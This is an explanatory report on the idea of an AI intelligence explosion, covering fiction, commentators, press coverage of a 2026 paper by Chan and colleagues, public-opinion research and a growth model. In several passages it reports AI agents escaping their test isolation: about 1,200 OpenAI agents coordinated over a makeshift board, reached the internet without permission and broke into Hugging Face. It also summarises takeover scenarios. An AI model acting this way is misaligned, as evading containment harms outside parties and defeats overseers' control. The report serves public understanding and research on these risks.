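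Researchers expect a large workforce of AI systems, whereas the films show a single machine. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research at about today's running costs, a single company's existing computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. The paper also recounts an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident resembles the story of Colossus and Guardian, though these agents had no voice and no plan to rule anyone.

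The film most associated with an AI's sudden awakening is *Terminator 2* (1991). Its military computer, Skynet, goes online on 4 August 1997, begins to learn "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war. A geometric rate is exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. Money in a savings account also grows this way, but Skynet is frightening because it goes from launch to nuclear war in 25 days.

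The mechanism that Chan and colleagues describe does not involve consciousness, and it has no single starting moment like the film's 2:14 a.m. They cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. That is very fast, but staff could follow it on a chart. Chan and colleagues also ask governments to collect data for detecting the onset of an intelligence explosion, which would be unnecessary if the onset were obvious. The film's speed is less far-fetched than it looks, though, because they think years of progress could fit into months or less.

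Self-improvement is rare in the famous works. Even Skynet was designed by engineers, who studied a chip from a robot that had travelled back in time. The idea does appear in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), where a police force destroys any AI caught trying to make itself smarter. Colossus gives its creator the plans for a larger machine and orders people to build it on Crete. In *Her* (2013), AI companions upgrade themselves until they lose interest in human company and leave.

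The plans for Crete are more realistic than code rewritten overnight, because a better AI system needs more than better code. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, and that experiments use up computing power. But some software improvements can go back into the research process almost at once, so rapid self-improvement is not entirely unrealistic. In *Hinton发了首篇RSI论文*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 梦瑶 (2026) writes that people used to ask whether an AI could change its own code and settings, and now ask whether AI can carry out the whole process of developing its successor and make that process faster.

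Transformer compares *The Matrix* and Skynet with the real prospect of automated AI research and treats the films as right about the underlying mechanism, though not the spectacle. That gives the films too much credit, since most of them show the takeover and skip the research. Campaigners also have to deal with the association with fiction. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* grants that the idea may sound like science fiction, then cites a survey of AI researchers to show that scientists take it seriously.

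### How commentators argue

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil plotted the computing power that a fixed sum of money could buy over about a century, on a scale that shows exponential growth as a straight line. The trend had continued through several changes of technology, from mechanical calculators to microchips, and he inferred that it would survive the next one. This is a respectable argument, and his 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looks much less eccentric now than it did then. He is less convincing when he plots milestones from the origin of life to the computer and finds that the gaps between them keep shrinking. Somebody had to choose the milestones, and people remember more of the recent ones. Kurzweil used other people's lists to guard against his own bias, but those people were likely to favor recent events too.

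*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each generation of AI agents to help build the next. Even when OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an agent that codes better than any human, its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would have without AI, because other parts of the research slow progress. In one ending AI systems kill humanity with biological weapons, and in the other the company slows down and a small group of people keeps control. Because the story gives dates, readers can check it against real events. However, its vivid detail can make it seem more likely, even though each added detail lowers the chance that it will come true exactly as written.

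In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. Their argument depends much more on what AI systems want than on how fast they improve. Companies train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, so they cannot choose precisely what the systems will want. In their view, a superintelligence that wanted almost anything other than what its makers intended would have no reason to leave people the resources they need to live, and it would win any conflict. If this is right, slow self-improvement would be as deadly as fast self-improvement once it produced a superintelligence. The argument gives good reason to worry about training methods that nobody fully understands, but it is less clear why everyone would die, since people might still get the goals close enough or stop development in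 time.

*Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) presents the idea to a general audience. The historian was writing from Silicon Valley, where a friend at Stanford University greeted him with "Welcome to the foothills of the singularity". He describes recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI trains each successive model, "resulting in an exponential development" towards something that is in many respects more intelligent than humans. His account involves a series of models instead of a single machine, but like Good, he takes for granted that progress will accelerate once AI does the training. As possible outcomes, he cites Elon Musk's "age of amazing abundance", with a 10–20% chance of murderous robots, and Geoffrey Hinton's "we're toast".

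Other writers call the explosion a myth. Kevin Kelly, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing. Chan and colleagues partly agree, saying that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so in general. But an explosion would only require machines that were good enough at AI research, not better at everything. François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a stronger objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that science already improves its own tools, yet has needed exponentially growing effort to maintain roughly steady progress. Researchers have since tried to measure whether this holds for AI.

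Some critics see the warnings as a form of marketing. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology "prophets" of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), group those who promise paradise with those who predict doom, because both tell the public that the technology is enormously powerful.

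This view has some merit, because a company that warns that its product might escape human control is also advertising a very capable product. The September 2026 paper has 22 authors, at least five of whom hold positions at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, and its most striking figures come from the companies' own reports.

The marketing theory is a poor general explanation, though. Good and Vinge gave their warnings decades before anyone had such a product to sell, and Hinton has become one of the most outspoken people about the dangers since he left Google. The paper also calls for measures that companies rarely want. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the institute where Alan Chan works, says these include auditors inside the companies, a speed limit on the growth of capabilities and the option to shut down risky experiments. Large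 companies can gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so the requests don't prove that the companies are sincere.

Actions that slow a company's own work are better evidence that its warnings are sincere. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports in *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη εποπτεία* (2026) that OpenAI suspended some model training in August and later suspended training of its most advanced models, after finding more misbehaviour by its agents. It also reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper, which would be unlikely if they were using the warnings as advertising. Even if a company had a selfish reason to give a warning, the warning could still be true.

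### What studies of news coverage found

New York Times coverage of AI was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout 1986 to 2016, according to *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017). Fast and Horvitz paid online workers to rate how optimistic paragraphs mentioning AI were and to identify the hopes or worries each one raised. Coverage grew sharply after 2009. One worry in the late 1980s was that AI was making too little progress. Fear of losing control of AI became more common in later years, as did concern about jobs and ethics.

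*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined articles about AI that five major newspapers published between 2009 and 2018. Business and technology were the main topics. Journalists mentioned benefits more often than risks but described the risks more specifically, which probably made them easier for readers to picture. They also tended to report particular events and products without saying much about the wider issue.

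In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) studied 760 articles from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. All three studies describe the press before ChatGPT, when it rarely covered the idea of an intelligence explosion.

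### How the press reported the September 2026 paper

By the autumn of 2026 it was news, and the reports on Chan and colleagues' paper show what happens to a hedged argument on its way to readers. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the paper on 28 September. The title is a question, and the text contains several important caveats:

- The evidence is preliminary, sometimes mixed and in some cases indirect.
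- At least four frictions push against an explosion: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that simply take time, such as training runs.
- Productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, though they are probably approaching it.
- A year's progress would take about five weeks only after full automation, and only if returns to research stayed at the levels estimated from past data and no other bottleneck emerged.

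The headlines of fourteen articles about the paper, from thirteen outlets and in seven languages, include none of these caveats. The articles are not a random sample, and four of them retell the same story from The Guardian. None of the headlines keeps the "What if" of the paper's title either, though it would have fit more easily than a discussion of diminishing returns.

The four versions of the Guardian story show how much the portrayal depends on the headline writer. Digi24's *„Nașii” AI avertizează asupra unei „explozii a inteligenței”*, from Romania, stays close to the paper and quotes the view that an explosion "could be the most important technological development". The explosion is "dangerous" in HotNews' *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, "uncontrolled" in enikos.gr's *«Νονοί» της ΑΙ προειδοποιούν για ανεξέλεγκτη «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*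 and "rapid" in MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026). "Rapid" is fair, since an intelligence explosion is fast by definition, but "uncontrolled" presents one of the risks discussed in the paper as part of the event.

Two South Korean headlines went further. In the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, the headline of 최 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”*, describes an intelligence explosion as the end of humanity. In iNews24, the headline of 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, describes it as a threat to humanity. Both articles explain further down that extinction is the most extreme possibility. In the paper, extinction is the most extreme outcome of one of three risks. The other two are capabilities that outpace society and the erosion of checks on power.

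Beyond the headlines, coverage of the limits varied widely. Olson's *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026), in the American outlet Axios, listed all four frictions, as did Diario TI's Spanish-language article *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*. 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a long article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, included a section on obstacles.

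| Article | Main point of the headline | Frictions named | Whether an explosion has begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson (Axios) | AI pioneers warn of an explosion | All four | Companies are "edging closer" |
| HotNews | A "dangerous" explosion | None | Threshold not reached (last sentence) |
| 최 (Seoul Shinmun) | The end of humanity | None | Not discussed |
| 정 (iNews24) | A threat to humanity | None | Not discussed |
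| 董 (Wallstreetcn) | A year's progress in perhaps five weeks | Three of the four | Threshold not clearly crossed |
| Diario TI | A report analyses the risks | All four | The paper doesn't claim that it has |

Olson's article overstates the authors' claim and later corrects it. Near the top, he writes that, according to the authors, models that can automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. Under the label "Reality check", he then writes that they consider one "far from certain". Anyone who stopped reading before that would have come away with the opposite of the authors' view of how likely an explosion is.

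A week later InfoCom published *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the only one of the fourteen whose headline calls the explosion itself "possible". The article gives three of the limits and credits Axios for them, although the paper was free to read. Without Olson's reality check, InfoCom's readers might not have heard about the limits either.

The five-week figure was especially popular in China. DeepTech深科技's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) put it at the start of the headline, qualified with "may", and added that an intelligence explosion was closer than people imagined. A tenfold speed-up turns 52 weeks into about five, but the conditions attached to the figure make it hard to interpret. 董 reported that research would have to be fully automated and that returns would have to hold up, but left out the condition that no other bottleneck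 emerges. That condition matters most, because the article goes on to describe several bottlenecks. Both 董 and 梦瑶 were more cautious than the researchers in calling five weeks an extreme case, a term the paper doesn't use for it.

Some news reports similarly dropped hedges from a forecast about automation. According to the paper, "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI will be able to automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Stan (2026) kept the word "tentative" in *The window for action may close*, for The Next Web. HotNews wrote that such projects "could" be fully automated by 2028, without mentioning extrapolation. 정 reported, as the researchers' own judgement, that AI could automate most such projects within two years.

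The outlets mostly presented the paper as the work of its famous authors. 董 and 梦瑶 both called it Hinton's first paper on recursive self-improvement, though he is listed fifth of 22 authors. None of the six articles in the table names Alan Chan, who is listed first. After Hinton and Bengio, journalists usually named the authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits the preference for industry sources that Brennen and colleagues found in 2018. None of the six articles quotes a researcher who doubts that an explosion will happen. HotNews came closest to including one when it mentioned that Yann LeCun, who shares the nickname "godfather of AI" with Hinton and Bengio, had not taken part.

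Diario TI covers the paper carefully in an article of ordinary length. It describes the evidence as preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect, and warns that Anthropic's observations about its own work do not independently confirm the paper's hypotheses. It also says that the recommendations are not evidence of an imminent loss of human control.

Like journalists, the paper's abstract and GovAI's summary left out caveats. The abstract says that much uncertainty remains but names none of the four frictions, and many reporters on a deadline read little beyond the abstract. GovAI's summary mentions diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks only as examples of frictions that the feedback loop could overcome, and it omits the statement that AI has not yet reached the threshold.

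## Whether media coverage changes what people believe

Reporters dropped most of the caveats from Chan and colleagues' paper on the intelligence explosion, but that matters only if coverage changes what readers think. It could do so in at least three ways, and each needs different evidence:

- Coverage could make people aware of a danger. Pollsters can check this by asking what people have heard about.
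- It could make people think the danger is likelier. Awareness doesn't show this, since a person can know all about a prediction and think it is nonsense. Researchers need to decide at random who reads the coverage, because people who choose to read about AI disasters probably differ from people who don't.
- It could crowd out other concerns. Testing this also takes random assignment, and researchers have to ask about the other concerns as well.

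Media coverage makes people aware of AI news, but less reliably than its volume suggests. In the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by The Straits Times, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most people in its August focus groups had not heard that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Earlier warnings also prompted little curiosity. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) notes that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a much-publicised statement on the subject in 2023.

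### Whether stories about extinction distract from other harms

Critics such as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the sets would differ in content more than in style.

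The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, roughly equivalent to one reader in four raising their rating by one point. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the smaller rise could be due to chance.

One result suggested that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment,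 people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.11 points higher.

The evidence that such headlines make a catastrophe seem more likely is less clear. Hoes and Gilardi's "capability" question was how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. This combines two beliefs, since a reader could think AI is able to destroy humanity without thinking that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the effects they report for existential risk come from the combined question.

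Their test of distraction also measures only what readers worry about. A respondent can rate every danger a ten, but legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. If talk of extinction takes up lawmakers' time, a survey of readers would not show it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

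### What other experiments found

Articles about catastrophe may do more to make people negative about AI in general than to convince them of a takeover. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, these readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The result was inconclusive for their beliefs about whether humans might lose control of AI.

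Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These factors suggest that a shift probably occurred, but they don't measure its size. The study compared readers only with themselves, with no similar group that read nothing, and it asked different questions about losing control before and after. Still, the pattern fits the polls, in which people seem to answer specific questions about AI from a general feeling.

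The experiment mainly tested whether human-like language changes opinions. Another 718 people read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Some versions described how the systems "think", while others described their mechanisms. When Hou and colleagues pooled the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures. Human-like wording may mislead readers in other ways, but it doesn't seem to make them more afraid in a single sitting.

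Other experiments show that an article's slant can change policy views. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation and positive ones reduced it. Messages had similar effects whether they came from a scientist or a journalist, which suggests that the famous names in coverage of Chan and colleagues' paper may have had little effect on readers' views.

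Telling people that AI will arrive soon has surprisingly little effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 Americans that job-threatening AI would come in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. Only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more credible. None of the dates did much to change support for retraining or a basic income. The experiment was about jobs, but it gives reason to doubt that a headline about 2028 will alarm readers more than one about 2050.

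Some evidence of persuasion is weak. In a pilot by Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of participants said that about three minutes of educational material had made them more concerned. Asking people whether something has just persuaded them encourages them to say yes. Hou and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for opinions before and after.

### Whether science fiction causes fear of AI

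*Great Expectations?*, a study of how people form expectations of social robots, notes that common worries, such as machines replacing people or escaping control, match typical science-fiction scenarios. Films may have caused these fears, but screenwriters also choose subjects that already frighten their audience.

A correlation between watching films about villainous AI and fearing AI would not show that the films cause the fear. People who are already uneasy about machines may seek out films about them, and a third factor, such as age, could affect both what people watch and how much they worry. Exposure is also difficult to measure. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* asked participants whether they had seen films, forums or news that portray AI as a villain, how often, and how unpleasant the experience was. People who dislike chatbots will probably remember more of these portrayals, and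 remember them as more unpleasant, so their fear could be influencing their answers about what they have seen.

The evidence on news also leaves cause and effect unclear. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 60% of those who paid attention to news about the politics and ethics of new technology supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 52% of all respondents. They write that attention "increased" support. But support was also 61% among people with a four-year degree, who may well read more news, so education could explain the whole difference. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* more cautiously describes the public's concern about unintended consequences as consistent with growing media attention to AI's dangers, and leaves future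 studies to test whether one causes the other.

Experiments can get around this, but only for brief exposure. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues showed people in a nationally representative survey a text that framed AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. Some also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs. People who read the progress text supported AI more. The pictures had no effect by themselves but changed the effect of the texts. The study did not test the effect of watching a whole film, and most adults have already seen decades of killer robots on screen, so researchers probably can't find an unexposed control group.

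After hearing about the Hugging Face break-in, participants in Engagious's August focus groups brought up *2001*, *Terminator* and *I, Robot*. The script had mentioned Hollywood, which must have prompted some of this. But people in the July groups presumably knew the same films, and many of them had found the script's warnings about catastrophe implausible. Films seem to have helped people picture the danger without persuading them that it was real.

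### The Harvard event

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) tested the effect of much greater exposure than a few headlines. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and the researchers could match identical surveys from before and after the event for 89 of them.

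Of the 89 audience members, 45 worked outside academia, 13 were retired, and only 13 were students of any kind. Nearly half said they had already heard or read a great deal about the subject or knew it at expert level.

The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one range. In all, 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

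| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The drop among self-described experts comes from two people, so it may mean nothing. Familiarity made no significant difference to the estimates people gave before the talk. If hearing the arguments permanently raised people's estimates, those who had heard them many times should have started higher. The effect may fade, or the newcomers who came to a talk with that title may have been unusually worried to begin with.

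The 89 people who completed both surveys were not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. People who thought the idea was silly mostly didn't attend, so we can't tell how they would have reacted. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have been unimpressed. There was no comparison group, Soares co-wrote the study, and people who have just spent an hour with him may feel some pressure to agree, even anonymously. The result shows that about an hour of argument can change the views of interested newcomers, at least while they are still at the event.

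### What drove opinion in 2026

The timing of the repeated polls makes it hard to check whether the summer's incidents and warnings frightened the public. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the break-in took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. The warnings peaked in September, when an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of extinction and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

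| Period in 2026 | Disclosures and warnings | Repeated polls |
|---|---|---|
| February–March | Before the incidents | Annenberg (first wave), Quinnipiac, Reuters/Ipsos (first asked in March) |
| 16 June–19 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in (16 July) | Annenberg (second wave) |
| 20 July–31 August | OpenAI links the break-in to its agents and publishes its report | Reuters/Ipsos |
| 1–20 September | Researcher resigns; Amodei's essay (12 September) | Reuters/Ipsos |
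| 21–30 September | Chan and colleagues' paper (28 September) | Quinnipiac (released 30 September) |

Annenberg's second wave ended a day before OpenAI made the link. The August Reuters/Ipsos poll was taken after the break-in became public, so comparing it with the September poll can't show the effect of that news. The share who saw AI as bad for society rose slightly between those two polls, but this could also be chance. The Straits Times reported that September's share was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, which shows that opinion was less negative before the summer but not by how much. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life barely changed over the summer.

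These polls therefore show little sign of a large shift in general opinion over a summer when most Americans noticed the news. They can't rule out a rise in fear of extinction or loss of control, because none of these pollsters asked the same question about either before and after.

Even with better polls, it would be hard to separate the effect of events from the effects of warnings and coverage. Hardly anyone saw the agents at work, so the public learned about the break-in from the news. Company leaders then issued warnings that the break-in made more believable, and journalists reported those too. Separating the effects would take an experiment in which some people heard only about the event and others heard only the warnings.

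Engagious came closest to testing whether coverage changes beliefs. It runs dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they react to a message as they listen. Its late July script gave the fears of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". This suggests that a concrete event persuades people who are not persuaded by expert warnings. But Engagious wanted a message that would win support for regulation, changed other parts of the script at the same time and gives no figures for the effect.

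Personal use of AI is an unlikely cause of growing fear. In an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*) found that using generative AI did not make people feel more at risk and improved their attitudes to it. Frequent use also did not rise in the first half of 2026, when the share of Americans who used AI many times a month or almost daily went from 38% to 34% in the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys.

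Distrust of technology companies and fear for jobs better explain why Americans were so negative in the first place. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trippenbach and colleagues found that in June 2025, 42% of people in five countries already thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. In Annenberg's summer wave, 58% expected AI to be bad for jobs, compared with 39% who expected it to be bad for the country overall.

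Trippenbach and colleagues also asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to pick the most and least compelling of 18 messages about AI. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers wanted to know how to mobilise the public, and their survey shows which messages people prefer but not which ones change their minds. Still, the results suggest that much of the support for slowing AI has little to do with takeover.

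Partisan cues may have pushed Democrats and Republicans apart without changing the average view. In Eom and colleagues' October 2025 survey, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans rated AI's risk to society at one of the top two levels. The 2026 YouGov poll that asked whether AI's risks were very serious found a 24-point gap. The difference in wording seems unlikely to explain a gap that large on its own, but President Trump's attacks on AI warnings could. However, Annenberg's party gap did not grow between its two waves, and politicians haven't divided neatly along party lines. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon have both called for federal action.

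The clearest change measured in 2026 was in opposition to local data centres, which grew sharply between Annenberg's two survey waves, mostly before the break-in became public. Voters can hear a data centre for themselves and may blame it for their electricity bills.

### How long effects last, and whether explanation lowers fear

Nobody knows how long the effects in these experiments last. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions soon after people finished reading, as did Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares measured them the same evening. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their survey can't track changes over time. In Annenberg's panel, members' average view of AI's impact on the country hardly changed between spring and summer, which suggests that either ordinary coverage had little effect or effects in different directions cancelled out. Experiments may also understate the effect of coverage,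 since reading a few headlines isn't the same as seeing similar ones for years.

There is even less evidence on whether explaining limits or uncertainty would calm people. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* reports that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also be more concerned about certain risks. This is a correlation, and it may arise because people who like a technology tend to learn about it. The closest experimental evidence gives little reason to expect that such explanations would reassure the public. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, only the most distant date raised worry. YouGov's 2023 experiment found that adding the critics' reply hardly changed support for a pause, and at Harvard, estimates rose despite Kestin's counterarguments. Engagious's groups also heard an optimistic script about health, food and the economy, and did not believe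 much of it.

None of these researchers told people about diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or the time that training takes. Researchers could easily test the effect of doing so by giving half the participants a news story about Chan and colleagues' paper as most outlets ran it, and the other half the same story with the four frictions included. Readers of the fuller version might think an explosion less likely, but they might also take the possibility more seriously, as Menon and Zhang's participants seem to have done with a forecast that sounded less extreme.

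## What exponential growth means for AI

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage in each period, so the quantity always takes the same time to double. People who write about AI use "exponential" more loosely, for almost any growth that looks fast. The difference matters because people who fear runaway self-improvement fear progress that keeps speeding up, while the percentage rate of strictly exponential growth stays the same.

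### Four kinds of growth

Suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 after a year. What happens next depends on the kind of growth:

- Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so the quantity reaches 3 after two years and 11 after ten.
- Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, so the quantity reaches 4 after two years and 1,024 after ten.
- Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the quantity passes every number you could name before the second year ends.
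- Growth that levels off can look exponential at first but slows down as it nears a ceiling. On a chart it makes an S-shaped curve, which mathematicians call a sigmoid.

Writers on AI apply "exponential" to all of these except the first. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, used it in the strict sense when he wrote in 2021 that "technological progress follows an exponential curve". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) quotes him and also discusses the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, who moves from the exponential improvement of computer hardware to runaway growth that people could hardly control. Exponential improvement doesn't imply runaway growth. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades without the growth becoming hard to control.

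*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) uses "exponential progression" to describe the scenario in *AI 2027*, where AI and AI research reinforce each other. If each round of reinforcement makes the next one quicker, the growth is faster than exponential and the term is inaccurate. The same applies to Vinge's phrase "exponential runaway".

People may also be calling growth exponential when it is about to level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues this about METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete has grown exponentially since 2019. METR had calculated that if its data followed an S-curve, the inflection point, after which growth slows, would be far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted their own S-curve and found that the inflection point had already passed. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts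 are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

### When self-improvement speeds up

Many economic models of self-improving AI build on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI software, it looks like this:

speed of improvement in A = L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is software efficiency, or how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, the developer needs half as much computing power to get the same ability. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, A doubled about every nine months.
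- L is research labour, the number of researchers at work.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. If β is 1, the same team keeps adding the same absolute amount to A, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of it.

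Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the percentage by which A rises in a year:

growth rate of A = L^λ · A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays fixed, this rate falls as A rises, so companies have to keep hiring to keep A growing exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that leading AI companies doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2023 to 2025.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L, and leaving out a constant for the amount of computing power, gives:

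growth rate of A = A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ through extra labour and divides it by 2^β because ideas become harder to find. Growth speeds up only if r = λ/β is above 1, a premise that Good left out.

When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times A doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate r from past data. Cunningham and colleagues use an r of about 1, right at the threshold, in their rough calculation.

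In this model, A measures only efficiency, so a higher A means more AI researchers but not cleverer ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord says the model really describes a "labour explosion". He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### A worked example

If β = 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year, each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

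| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) take | Endless doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 6.5 years | 30 years | Forever |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years | Forever |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |

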